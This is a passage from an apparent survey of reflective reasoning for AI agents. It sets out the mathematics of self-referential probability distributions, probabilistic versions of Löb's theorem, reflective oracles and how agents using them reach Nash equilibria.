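### Two sentences about their own probability

By the diagonalization lemma there is a sentence H for which T proves

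H ↔ P(H) < 1/2.

Suppose Pr(H) is below 1/2. By the principle, Pr assigns probability 1 to P(H) < 1/2, which implies H, so Pr(H) is 1, a contradiction. Now suppose Pr(H) is above 1/2. Then Pr assigns probability 1 to P(H) > 1/2, which implies that H is false, so Pr(H) is 0, again a contradiction. Pr(H) must therefore be exactly 1/2.

When H has probability 1/2, the principle no longer settles whether H is true. Pr assigns probability 1 to P(H) lying between 0.499 and 0.501, or between any closer bounds on either side of 1/2, but only probability 1/2 to P(H) being very slightly below 1/2. Yudkowsky uses a similar sentence with a threshold of 30%. A reasoner that follows the principle gives that sentence a probability of 30%, and thinks there is about a 30% chance that this probability is very slightly below the threshold and a 70% chance that it is very slightly above.

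The second sentence, G, has its threshold at the top of the scale:

G ↔ P(G) < 1.

If Pr(G) were below 1, Pr would assign probability 1 to the statement P(G) < 1 and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. So Pr(G) = 1. But then G is false as a claim about Pr, so Pr assigns probability 1 to a false statement about itself. The error is smaller than any positive fraction, because Pr also assigns probability 1 to the statements that P(G) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on.

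These sentences show why the inequalities must be strict. If the principle allowed a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b, we could set both a and b to 1/2. Pr would then be certain that P(H) is exactly 1/2 and therefore that H is false, so H could not have probability 1/2. The converse of the strict principle also fails, because Pr is certain that P(G) < 1 although Pr(G) is 1. In the discussion of the announcement, one author called the loss modest and compared it to programming, where he never relied on exact comparisons between decimal numbers.

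### Why such a distribution exists

The existence proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. A graph drawn in a square shows the idea. The possible values of P(H), from 0 to 1, run along the bottom, and the height above each value x is the probability that H ought to have if P(H) were x. This is 1 for every x below 1/2 and 0 from 1/2 onwards. A value that describes itself correctly would lie on the diagonal of the square, where the two numbers are equal. An unbroken curve from the left side to the right would have to meet the diagonal, but this graph jumps over it. If a vertical line fills the jump, so that every value from 0 to 1 is allowed at x = 1/2, the graph meets the diagonal at 1/2.

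Kakutani's theorem makes this work in more dimensions. Let K be a set of points, and let f assign to each point x in K a set f(x) of points in K. Then some x belongs to its own set f(x), provided that

- K is not empty, it contains the straight line between any two of its points (it is *convex*), and every sequence in K has a subsequence that converges to a point in K (it is *compact*);
- each f(x) is convex and not empty;
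- f has a *closed graph*, which means that if points xₙ converge to x, and points yₙ in f(xₙ) converge to y, then y is in f(x).

Kakutani proved this for finitely many dimensions. A distribution has one coordinate for each of infinitely many sentences, so the proof needs Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg's extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions.

Let K be the set of coherent distributions that give T probability 1. T is consistent, so it has a model, a structure in which all its axioms are true. We can interpret P in that structure in any way, then give each true sentence probability 1 and each false sentence probability 0. The resulting distribution is in K, so K is not empty. A mixture of two coherent distributions obeys the same equations as its parts, so K is convex. K is also compact. From any sequence of distributions in K, we can pick a subsequence along which the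 probability of the first sentence converges, then a further subsequence for the second sentence, and so on through the list. Each coherence condition involves only a few sentences, so it still holds in the limit.

A distribution Q in K can be described by listing every sentence a < P(φ) < b for which a < Q(φ) < b is true. Let f(Q) be the set of distributions in K that assign probability 1 to every sentence on this list. If Q belongs to f(Q), then Q assigns probability 1 to every sentence in its own description, as the reflection principle requires.

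It remains to check f:

- f(Q) is not empty. Take a model of T and interpret P as Q. Everything on the list is true there, so the distribution that gives probability 1 to the truths of this model is in f(Q). It usually differs from Q. If Q(H) is 0.3, then H is true in the model and receives 1.
- f(Q) is convex, because a mixture of two distributions that are both certain of a sentence is certain of it too.
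- The graph is closed. Suppose distributions Qₙ converge to Q, and distributions Rₙ in f(Qₙ) converge to R. If a < Q(φ) < b, then Qₙ(φ) also lies strictly between a and b from some n onwards. From that point every Rₙ is certain that a < P(φ) < b, and so is R.

The last step would fail with weak inequalities. Suppose the values Qₙ(H) are 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on. They converge to 1/2, but none of them satisfies 1/2 ≤ Qₙ(H) ≤ 1/2, so R need not assign probability 1 to the statement that P(H) is exactly 1/2.

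### What the distribution cannot do

The proof gives no method for finding the distribution, and no program could compute it. Suppose T is Peano arithmetic. A program that approximated Pr closely would give every theorem a value above 1/2 and every refutable sentence a value below 1/2. Let D be the sentence "the program gives this sentence at most 1/2". Peano arithmetic can check the program's output, so it refutes D if the value is above 1/2 and proves D otherwise. Either way, the program fails on D, just as a predictor fails on the contrary program. The same argument applies to every coherent distribution, whether or not it describes itself, because a coherent distribution gives every theorem probability 1.

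In the original theorem, P is a new symbol with no definition. Christiano asked whether a formula could instead define a distribution that is reflective about that same formula. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* constructs such a distribution, again using Kakutani's theorem. A program can approximate it, and its outputs converge to the right values, but nobody can tell how large the error is at any stage.

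Infinite conjunctions cause a different problem. Pr assigns probability 1 to P(G) being below 1, and T proves that any number below 1 is below it by at least 1/k for some whole number k. Pr therefore assigns probability 1 to the existence of such a k for P(G). But for each specific whole number, Pr also assigns probability 1 to the claim that k is not that number. Any finite set of these denials has joint probability 1, while the sentence "no whole number k will do" has probability 0. Every structure to which Pr gives any weight must therefore contain nonstandard numbers, like the structures in which the waterfall theories hold.

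Requiring the probability of "for all n, A(n)" to be the limit of the probabilities of A(0), of A(0) and A(1), and so on would rule this out. But it would also force every true sentence about ordinary whole numbers to have probability 1 and every false one to have probability 0, so "has probability 1" would be a truth predicate for these sentences. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) applies Tarski's theorem to distributions of this kind and concludes that no formula of arithmetic can define one.

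Finally, the distribution gives probability 0 to the reflection principle when the principle is stated as a single sentence about the distribution itself. It does give probability 1 to each particular sentence a < P(φ) < b that the principle requires. Let R be the sentence that P is coherent and that, for all φ, a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then P gives "a < P(φ) < b" probability 1. If R holds and P(G) is below 1, then "P(G) < 1" has probability 1, and so does G, which is a contradiction. R therefore implies that P(G) is 1, which makes G false. Since Pr gives G probability 1, it gives R probability 0, even though Pr has the properties that R describes.

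*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves the same limit. The hope had been to find a distribution that gave its own reflection principle positive probability, then condition on that principle, perhaps repeatedly, to get a reasoner with more and more knowledge of itself. This fails because the principle has probability 0 and so cannot be conditioned on. In the comments, a participant recalls that Christiano had a proof that allowing a small fixed margin of error would not give the universal sentence positive probability, but the commenter who sketches the proof asks someone to check the details and write them up. A distribution does appear able to be certain of a much weaker principle, which allows its estimates of its own expectations to be wrong as long as the errors cancel on average.

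The conflict doesn't depend on the details of Christiano's construction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) starts from a minimal theory in which everything provable has probability 1. Add the axiom that if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1. A sentence that means "my probability is not 1" then leads to a contradiction:

1. The axiom implies that if the sentence had probability 1, its negation would too. So it does not have probability 1.
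2. That is what the sentence means, so the theory has proved it.
3. Everything provable has probability 1, which contradicts step 1.

The new axiom might still be true of some particular distribution. The contradiction arises because making it an axiom also makes it certain.

### Philosophers and the same sentence

Philosophers were debating the sentence H at about the same time. Many philosophers hold that a rational person's credences, or degrees of belief, obey the laws of probability. A popular argument is that credences that break those laws are needlessly inaccurate. In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie used a sentence like H to argue that the pursuit of accuracy can instead require breaking them.

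Let H now mean "my credence in H is below 1/2". We can measure a person's inaccuracy about H and its negation by adding the squared differences between her credences and the truth values, which are 1 for true and 0 for false. If she obeys the laws of probability, she has some credence x in H and 1 − x in its negation. When x is below 1/2, H is true and her inaccuracy is 2(1 − x)², which is more than 1/2. When x is 1/2 or higher, H is false and her inaccuracy is 2x², which is at least 1/2. If she instead breaks the laws of probability by having credence 1/2 in H and credence 1 in its negation, H is false and her inaccuracy is 1/4, which is lower than she could achieve by obeying them.

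Catrin Campbell-Moore replied in 2015 that this way of scoring credences is at fault, because it recommends other things that seem irrational. The person with the lowest score is wrong about her own mind. Her credence in H is 1/2, so she should know that H is false, since H claims that this credence is below 1/2. She also gives different credences to logically equivalent sentences. "H or H" is false too, but her credence in it doesn't affect whether it is true, so the most accurate credence in it is 0. The reply seems right only if one already thinks that self-knowledge matters more than accuracy, but a person can indeed improve her score on Caie's measure by arranging the facts to suit her credences.

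Campbell-Moore's own proposal, in *How to express self-referential probability*, builds on Saul Kripke's theory of truth. Kripke starts with no truth values for sentences about truth and assigns them in stages, each based on the earlier ones, until no more can be assigned. The liar sentence never gets one. Campbell-Moore applies the same procedure to a collection of possible worlds with probabilities attached. Some sentences get a range of probabilities instead of a single value, and for some of them the range is 0 to 1. She also restates the self-knowledge principle using a truth predicate. Roughly, if it is *true* that the probability of φ is at least a, then it is certain that this is true. For a sentence like H, the condition is never settled, so the principle does not lead to a contradiction.

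Christiano and his co-authors had considered theories of this type and found them unsatisfying. Such a language has no predicate for checking whether a sentence is undefined, and many harmless sentences about the language itself are undefined along with the paradoxes. Their distribution gives every sentence a definite probability but makes tiny errors about itself. For an agent deciding whether to rely on a successor, a definite probability is more useful than a range of 0 to 1.

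### Löb's theorem for probabilistic belief

Soon after the draft appeared, Stuart Armstrong asked whether Löb's theorem still causes problems for a reflective distribution. Under a probabilistic version of the theorem, a system that can prove "if A has probability at least 90%, then A" could also prove A, and the same would hold for any other threshold above 0. This would prevent the system from proving that its confident beliefs are true, just as the original theorem prevents a theory from proving that everything it proves is true.

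Armstrong found that the theorem is false for any reasonable system. Let A be 0 = 1. The system can prove that 0 ≠ 1, so it can prove that 0 ≠ 1 has a probability close to 1. If it knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that 0 = 1 does not have a probability of at least 90%. It therefore proves "if 0 = 1 has probability at least 90%, then 0 = 1", because the first half is false, but it does not prove 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic cannot take the corresponding step of proving that 0 = 1 is unprovable, because that would mean proving its own consistency.

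He also located the step where Löb's proof fails. The proof requires that whenever the system believes something, it also believes that it believes it. In the probabilistic setting this holds only with a small loss. If φ has probability at least 90%, the system can be sure only that the probability is above 89.9%, or some other figure below 90%. Löb's argument uses a sentence L that means "if L has probability at least 90%, then A". Because of the loss, the argument yields only "if L has probability at least 90.1%, then A". This is weaker than L, so the argument cannot conclude L. The loss can be arbitrarily small, but the proof would work if it were zero.

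Maurmann's *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) reached the same obstacle starting from Henkin's question. Let K be the sentence "my probability is above 1/2". The principle requires Pr(K) to be 1 if it is above 1/2 and 0 if it is below 1/2. So Pr(K) can be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the principle does not determine which. Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question, and Maurmann wanted a probabilistic theorem that would determine Pr(K).

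His attempt uses a sentence L that means "if P(L) is above 0, then P(A) is 1". Suppose Pr(L) is above 0. Then Pr assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(L) is above 0, so it assigns positive probability to P(A) being 1. By the converse of the reflection principle, Pr(A) is 1. So either Pr(L) is 0 or Pr(A) is 1, which is what L means. L still need not have probability 1, because the reflection principle covers only strict inequalities, and this fact involves an exact 0 and an exact 1. If A is not certain, L has probability 0 even though L is true of the distribution.

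Maurmann calls the converse an "anti-Löb" principle because it means that the distribution's judgments about its own probabilities are trustworthy. That description is accurate from the outside, but the distribution itself cannot assert the general principle, because R has probability 0.

### From escaping the theorem to trusting a successor

Escaping Löb's theorem does not by itself show that an agent will trust its successor. Armstrong's counterexample works because the system knows that 0 = 1 is improbable, but that knowledge gives it no reason to rely on a later judgment about the sluice. He nevertheless thought that identical agents could now trust one another to within an arbitrarily small error, if someone could find a suitable computable distribution. Yudkowsky was more cautious, warning in his announcement that the Löbian obstacle was not resolved and that resolving it would take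 a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it. He and Herreshoff had left the probabilistic case open in their tiling paper.

Part of the difficulty is that an agent that respects the Vingean principle needs general claims about its successor. If the successor has only a few possible actions, a few instances of the reflection principle may be enough, and the agent is certain of each instance. If the claim must cover unlimited possibilities, the agent needs something like R.

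A reflective distribution can also lead to poor decisions. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes an agent that can choose option B, which pays 5, or option A, which pays 10 if a certain sentence is false and nothing if it is true. The sentence means that its own probability is below 10%, so its probability is exactly 10%, and A should be worth 9 on average. But if the agent is certain that it will choose B, choosing A has probability 0, and the reflection principle puts no useful limits on what the agent believes conditional on choosing A. The distribution can then make the sentence more likely than not *if the agent chooses A*. On that assumption A is worth less than 5, so the agent chooses B, as it predicted.

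Fallenstein showed that the button problem returns as well. In a simple version, an endless line of agents all consult the same reflective distribution. Pressing the button takes a little effort, so each agent presses it if the probability that a later agent will do so is below 99%, and otherwise waits. Suppose this probability is below 99% for some agent. Every agent after the next one also comes after this one, so the probability for the next agent is below 99% too. By the reflection principle, the distribution assigns probability 100% to this fact, and therefore to the next agent pressing. But then the probability that an agent after this one will press is 100%, which contradicts the supposition. The probability is therefore at least 99% for every agent, so nobody ever presses the button. The distribution's errors about its own probabilities are infinitesimal, but it gives a probability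 of at least 99% to something that never happens.

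## Reflective oracles (2015)

A reflective distribution has to give a probability to every sentence of its language, and much of the difficulty comes from sentences that generalize over all numbers or over all the distribution's own probabilities. In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano replaced sentences with programs, and the only questions in their setting are about how likely a given program is to output 1. A program that stops has taken finitely many steps, so its output depends on only finitely many probabilities.

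Christiano had suggested this version in a comment on Fallenstein's earlier construction, which still dealt with sentences of set theory. In *Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria*, Jessica Taylor (posting as jessicata, 2015) then shared a draft that connected it to game theory. Classical game theory begins with a list of the players, but MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* points out that players in the real world are as much a part of the environment as rocks or clouds. The goal was an agent that could model other agents, including equally powerful ones, as ordinary parts of its surroundings, which falls under self-prediction among the three kinds of self-trust.

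### Questions about programs

An oracle machine is a program that can flip coins and put questions to an oracle, a black box whose answers may be random. A question is a pair (M, p), where M is an oracle machine and p is a fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose for now that M is certain to stop and output 0 or 1. Write P(M = 1) for the probability that M outputs 1 when it uses the oracle O. Then O is reflective if, for every such M and p,

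- O answers 1 with certainty if P(M = 1) > p;
- O answers 0 with certainty if P(M = 1) < p.

If P(M = 1) equals p, O may return 1 with any probability. M may itself call O, including on other machines that call O.

A binary search using these yes-or-no answers can estimate P(M = 1) to any desired precision. Suppose the true value is 0.3. The oracle answers 0 when p is 1/2, 1 when p is 1/4 and 0 when p is 3/8, so the value lies between 1/4 and 3/8. Each further question halves the range. If p equals the true value, the answer is random, but the search still converges on that value. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, note that the search uses M's code but never runs M. Two programs can therefore predict each other without simulating each other forever. The search cannot establish that the value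 is *exactly* 0.3, and according to Wyeth and colleagues this is how the oracle avoids the diagonal argument.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) states explicitly that the oracle draws each random answer independently, even when it gets the same question twice. If the same question always got the same answer, and a player in Matching Pennies chose heads or tails by asking the oracle, the opponent could ask the same question, learn the choice and win every round.

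### A machine that does the opposite

The contrary program from the first section has a counterpart here. Let M be a machine that obtains its own code, queries the oracle on (M, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returns 1 with probability q, then P(M = 1) is 1 − q.

- Suppose q is below 1/2. Then M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle has to answer 1 with certainty, and q is 1.
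- Suppose q is above 1/2. Then M outputs 1 with probability below 1/2, so the oracle has to answer 0 with certainty, and q is 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so q is 1/2. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this holds for every reflective oracle. If an oracle never randomized, q would be 0 or 1, so every reflective oracle must sometimes randomize.

The random answer can be biased. If M asks about (M, 0.3) instead and again outputs the opposite of the answer, the same reasoning gives P(M = 1) = 0.3, so the oracle has to answer 1 with probability 0.7.

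The contrary machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle correctly answers whether this probability is above or below any other p, and its answer is random only at p = 1/2, where neither "above" nor "below" would be true. By contrast, the reflective distribution could not assign probability 1 to a statement of its own exact probability for the similar sentence H.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

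The existence proof again uses the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. It looks for two functions at once:

- query(M, p), the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (M, p);
- eval(M), the probability that M outputs 1.

Let A be the set of all such pairs of functions, accurate or not. Each pair is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, so A is convex and compact. For each pair (query, eval), let f(query, eval) be the set of pairs (query′, eval′) that correct it in the following way.

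The new answers must match the old eval, so query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) > p, 0 if eval(M) < p, and any number from 0 to 1 if eval(M) = p.

The new eval′ looks one step ahead. Treat a machine that is partway through a run as a machine in its own right, so that each step leads from one machine to another. The value of eval′(M) then depends on M's first step:

1. If M takes an ordinary step and becomes N, then eval′(M) = eval(N).
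2. If M flips a coin and becomes N with probability r and N′ otherwise, then eval′(M) = r·eval(N) + (1 − r)·eval(N′).
3. If M stops, eval′(M) is 1 if the output is 1 and 0 if the output is 0. For any other output it can be any number from 0 to 1.
4. If M puts a question to the oracle and becomes N′ after the answer 1 and N after the answer 0, then eval′(M) = s·eval(N′) + (1 − s)·eval(N), where s is the old query's probability of answering 1 to that question.

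Each f(query, eval) is non-empty and convex, as Kakutani's theorem requires, because each condition either fixes a number or allows any value from 0 to 1.

The remaining step is to show that f has a closed graph. Suppose the pairs (queryₙ, evalₙ) converge to (query, eval), and the pairs (query′ₙ, eval′ₙ) in f(queryₙ, evalₙ) converge to (query′, eval′). The conditions on eval′ use only addition and multiplication, so they still hold in the limit. If eval(M) > p, then evalₙ(M) > p from some n onwards, so query′ₙ(M, p) is 1, and so is its limit query′(M, p). The case eval(M) < p is the same with 0 in place of 1, and if eval(M) = p there is nothing to check. In a comment on *Multibit reflective oracles* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2015), Wyeth points out that checking sequences is enough in a similar proof because there are only countably many coordinates.

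By the theorem, some pair belongs to its own f. Its query function is right about its eval function, but one still has to show that eval gives the machines' real probabilities. Let the oracle answer according to query. For every number of steps t,

(probability that M outputs 1 within t steps) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − (probability that M outputs 0 within t steps).

For t = 0 this means only that eval(M) lies between 0 and 1. If it holds for t, it also holds for t + 1, because the real probabilities obey the same one-step equations as eval. As t grows, the inequalities become

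P(M = 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ P(M ≠ 0).

P(M ≠ 0) includes the runs that never stop. If M is certain to stop and output 0 or 1, P(M = 1) equals P(M ≠ 0), so eval(M) is exactly P(M = 1) and the oracle is reflective.

A small change to the proof gives a stronger theorem. If we fix the answers to some questions in advance, even wrongly, and have f always return them, there is still an oracle that gives those answers and is right about every other question.

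### Machines that may never stop

The inequalities also extend the definition to machines that might run forever. The oracle answers 1 when p is below eval(M) and 0 when p is above it, and eval(M) can be any number that the inequalities and the one-step conditions allow. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, its value lies between 0.3 and 0.5. For a machine that only loops, the one-step conditions require only that its value equal itself, so any value from 0 to 1 is allowed.

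Wyeth and colleagues describe this as redistributing the probability that a machine loses by not halting, so that its output probabilities add up to 1. Two programs that both loop forever may get different values. The 2016 conference paper *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* used a looser definition, under which the oracle may randomize at every p in the range. Wyeth and colleagues return to a single switching point, partly because the looser definition is hard to extend to machines with more than two possible outputs.

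This freedom can do harm. In the button example, each agent in an endless line has a machine that goes through the later agents in order and outputs 1 as soon as one of them presses the button. An agent waits if the oracle answers that its machine outputs 1 with probability above 99%, and otherwise presses. A reflective oracle can give all these machines the value 1, in which case every agent waits and nobody presses the button. The value 1 is permissible because none of the machines ever stops.

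### Why not a halting oracle?

A halting oracle does not help an agent predict an opponent that also consults it. One could add a stronger oracle for programs that use the halting oracle, then a still stronger one, and so on, but an agent at any level could predict only the agents below it, not those at its own level. Kusum describes the same problem for ideal predictors. Take all the hypotheses that use some deterministic oracle. No program with that oracle can compute the forecasts of the best predictor for those hypotheses. A stronger oracle makes the forecasts computable, but it also allows new hypotheses, and no program with the stronger oracle can compute the best predictor for the larger class.

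A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can query it, but it does not decide which programs halt. Consider a machine that runs some program and outputs 1 if the program halts. If the oracle assigns this machine a high value, the program may still run forever, because the oracle can assign high values to machines that never halt.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that no machine can, with every reflective oracle, output 1 with probability above 1/2 for programs that halt and below 1/2 for the rest. If such a machine existed, asking the oracle about it would settle every halting question with certainty. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and answers to halting questions would show when an approximation to such an oracle will no longer change by more than a small amount. A machine C could therefore calculate, to within 1/3, the probability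 that the oracle answers 1 to (C, 1/2). Let C output 0 if its estimate is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Because C's output is definite, the oracle has to predict it with certainty, but C then outputs the opposite, which is a contradiction. The contrary machine avoided this contradiction because it received only a single random answer, not the probability of that answer.

### An agent that asks one question

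Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano use the oracle to build an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT), choosing the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. Suppose the agent can perform act 1 or act 0. It has a world model W, an oracle machine that takes an act as input and outputs the resulting utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. W can be random, and it can contain other agents that use the same oracle.

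Let E be the machine that runs W once for each act, obtains the utilities u(act 1) and u(act 0), and flips a coin that comes up 1 with probability

(u(act 1) − u(act 0) + 1)/2.

The difference between the utilities lies between −1 and 1, so this number lies between 0 and 1. E outputs the result of the flip. The agent asks the oracle about (E, 1/2) and performs the act whose number the oracle returns.

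To see that this choice maximizes expected utility, write U₁ and U₀ for the expected utilities of the two acts. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so P(E = 1) = (U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2.

- If U₁ > U₀, then P(E = 1) is above 1/2. The oracle answers 1 and the agent performs act 1.
- If U₁ < U₀, then P(E = 1) is below 1/2. The oracle answers 0 and the agent performs act 0.
- If U₁ = U₀, then P(E = 1) is 1/2. The answer may be random, but both acts are equally good.

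For example, suppose act 1 pays $20, act 0 pays $15, and utility is proportional to money. If $20 has utility 1, then $15 has utility 0.75. E outputs 1 with probability (1 − 0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.625, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes the $20.

Now suppose act 1 pays $20 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. E's coin has bias 0.625 in 70% of runs and (0 − 0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.125 in the other 30%. E therefore outputs 1 with probability 0.4375 + 0.0375 = 0.475, so the agent takes the $15. This is the right choice because act 1 is now worth 0.7 on average, less than the 0.75 from taking the $15.

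The agent never calculates an expected utility. It can choose between two acts by asking the oracle a single question, even if W contains an enormous number of possible outcomes. If there are more than two acts, the agent can compare them two at a time, keeping the better one each time.

The agent's reasoning is causal because W receives the act as an input rather than getting it by running the agent's code. If W contains a machine that predicts the agent by asking the oracle about it, the probability of each prediction is the same whether W is run with act 0 or act 1. The agent therefore ignores the evidence that its choice would give about what the machine predicted. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, so this agent always defects, even against an exact copy of itself, although both would do better if both cooperated.

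### From oracle answers to Nash equilibrium

When several of these agents play a game against one another, they play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a game where each player has two acts, player i's world model takes an act for player i, runs the other players' code to get their acts, and returns player i's payoff. This doesn't cause an infinite regress, because each player i's code queries the oracle once, about a machine Eᵢ, and then stops.

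Let sᵢ be the probability that player i performs act 1, which is also the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (Eᵢ, 1/2). The oracle draws its answers independently, so in player i's world model each other player j performs act 1 with probability sⱼ, independently of the rest. If act 1 is better for player i against those probabilities, sᵢ is 1, and if act 0 is better, sᵢ is 0. If the acts are equally good, sᵢ can be any probability, and no other strategy would do better. Each player's strategy is therefore a best response to the others, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

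In Matching Pennies, let A be the player who wins when the choices match, and B the other player. Act 1 is heads, winning has utility 1 and losing 0, and a and b are the probabilities that A and B play heads. For A, heads is worth b and tails is worth 1 − b, so

P(E_A = 1) = (b − (1 − b) + 1)/2 = b.

A's question therefore amounts to whether B plays heads more than half the time. Heads is worth 1 − a to B and tails is worth a, so P(E_B = 1) = 1 − a.

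Suppose b is above 1/2. Then the oracle's answer makes A always play heads, so a is 1. P(E_B = 1) is then 0 and B always plays tails, so b is 0, a contradiction. If b is below 1/2, A always plays tails and B always plays heads, so b is 1, which is also a contradiction. So b is 1/2. If a were anything other than 1/2, B would always make the same choice and b would be 0 or 1, so a must be 1/2 as well.

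The random choice between heads and tails comes from the oracle, not from either player's code. The oracle has to answer both players' questions with a fair coin flip. Each player can find out the other's probabilities as accurately as it likes but still cannot predict the other's next move.

Participants in a 2015 workshop tried dropping the independence requirement. The *MIRIx Stanford report* describes a single random draw that fixes all the oracle's answers at once, with the reflection conditions otherwise almost unchanged. This gives a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which each act only has to be best against the overall distribution of the other players' acts. In Matching Pennies, both players could then always make the same choice, heads half the time and tails half the time. Each player faces an opponent who plays heads half the time, so neither act looks better than the other, but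 B loses every round.

### From equilibria back to oracles

Every Nash equilibrium of such a game also comes from some reflective oracle. To show this, we first fix the oracle's answers to the players' questions at the equilibrium probabilities. These answers meet the reflection conditions by the definition of equilibrium. The stronger existence theorem then guarantees an oracle that gives these answers and is right about all other questions. Its other answers don't affect the players, because the players and the machines they ask about query the oracle only on questions whose answers are already fixed.

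One can also use games to prove that reflective oracles exist, at least for a finite set of questions. The set has to be closed, meaning that the machines in it query the oracle only on questions in the set. Suppose also that these machines all stop within some fixed number of steps. Each question (M, p) gets a player, who receives p for choosing 0 and the output of M for choosing 1, where M is run with other players' choices in place of the oracle's answers. The player does best to choose 1 if P(M = 1) is above p and 0 if it is below, which is how a reflective oracle would answer.

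However, M may ask the same question twice, or ask about itself, and a single choice by a single player can't provide several independent answers. The game therefore needs extra players that choose independently but with the same probability as the original. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano have a variant of Matching Pennies that does this. Let the original player choose 1 with probability q, and add a copier, which chooses 1 with probability c, and a checker, which makes one of two bets:

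- "too high" pays the checker 1 if the copier chose 1 and the original chose 0, so it is worth c(1 − q) on average;
- "too low" pays the checker 1 if the copier chose 0 and the original chose 1, so it is worth (1 − c)q.

The difference between these values is c − q. The copier gets a payoff of 1 for choosing 0 when the checker bets "too high" and for choosing 1 when the checker bets "too low". If c were above q, the checker would always bet "too high", the copier would always choose 0, and c would be 0, which is not above q. If c were below q, the copier would always choose 1, and c would be 1, which is not below q. So c equals q in every equilibrium.

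Even with enough copies for every call, the game is still finite, and John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium. The players' probabilities in that equilibrium are the oracle's answers. Finding a reflective oracle for a finite closed set like this therefore means solving a finite game.

### The oracle selects the equilibrium

Many games have several equilibria, and the reflection conditions do not favor any of them. For the two dam controllers from the first section, suppose holding water back is worth 1/2, and releasing it is worth 1 if the other dam holds and 0 if the other dam releases too. Releasing is better exactly when the other controller releases with probability below 1/2. The three equilibria are that only the upstream dam releases, that only the downstream dam releases, or that each releases with probability 1/2, in which case both release at once a quarter of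 the time.

The controllers' code, goals and world models can be the same in all three cases. Only the oracle differs, so their reasoning doesn't determine what they do. The exception is when both controllers run exactly the same code and ask the oracle exactly the same question. They then release with the same probability, which leaves only the equilibrium at 1/2.

Game theorists have long tried to explain how players arrive at one equilibrium out of many. With reflective oracles, the problem becomes how to explain the choice of oracle, because the oracle, as Wyeth and colleagues put it, "selects a commonly-known fixed point". The agents can predict one another because they share an oracle whose answers about all of them are already correct.

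Several proposals restrict the choice of oracle. The *MIRIx Stanford report* uses the "trembling hand" from game theory, adding a little noise to every oracle call and keeping only the oracles that remain as the noise goes to zero. Suppose two players each get a dollar if both press a button, and nothing otherwise. An oracle under which neither ever presses is reflective, because pressing alone gains nothing. With noise, each player presses with some small probability ε, so the other can expect to gain ε dollars by pressing. E then outputs 1 with probability (1 + ε)/2, so the oracle has to answer 1, which rules out the equilibrium where neither presses. But in the dam game, the noise does not remove either of the equilibria in which one dam releases and the other holds.

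*Cooperative oracles introduction* proposes choosing the oracle by how well the players do under it. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates with exactly the probability that the other cooperates. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is then consistent, and both players would prefer 1. The proposal is to choose an oracle that is Pareto-optimal for the players and the machines they ask about, meaning that no alternative would make one of them better off without making another worse off. If every machine counted, every oracle would be Pareto-optimal, because for each machine with a utility function there is another with the opposite utility function. The proposal chooses only among oracles that report the players' behavior accurately, so it cannot make the one-question agents cooperate.

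The set of reflective oracles is also awkward to work with. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* considers a machine that asks about (M, 1/2), where M is the machine itself, and outputs the answer unchanged. The oracle may answer 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, the same three values as for the sentence K in the previous section. It cannot answer 1 with probability 1/4, halfway between two permitted values, because the machine would then output 1 less than half the time and the answer would have to be 0. As a result, there is in general no way to assign oracles to a set of machines so that the oracle changes continuously with the machines' numerical settings, and a slight change in an agent's policy can make the oracle's answers jump.

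*Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* describes a player whose opponent flips a fair coin. The player asks the oracle up to twice whether the coin comes up 1 with probability above 1/2. Because the probability is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability q. The player then makes move 1 with probability q², move 2 with probability q(1 − q) and move 3 with probability 1 − q. These probabilities are 25%, 25% and 50% if q is 1/2, and move 1 is certain if q is 1. An even mixture of the two would give 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%, but no oracle produces it, since getting 62.5% for move 1 requires a q of about 0.79, which makes the other probabilities about 16.6% and 20.9%. This is an obstacle to the plan behind cooperative oracles, which was to choose an outcome from the space of strategies and then find an oracle that produces it.

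The correlated version in *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* does allow mixtures. It picks a whole set of answers at random, and each answer must be correct given that the oracle returned it. Agents who use it play a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends an act to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. For the dams, the signal could determine at random which one releases, and each controller would then get 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 when both randomize separately. But this version covers only finitely many machines, all of which must provably halt, and no question may depend on the probability of its own answer. It therefore excludes the contrary machine, which the original oracle could handle.

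Wyeth and colleagues have a more basic objection to assuming that players will play a Nash equilibrium. They say it isn't clear why players should learn to play any particular one. The agents in this section don't learn, since each starts with the rules of the game and the other players' code.

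## Learning among equally powerful agents (2015–2025)

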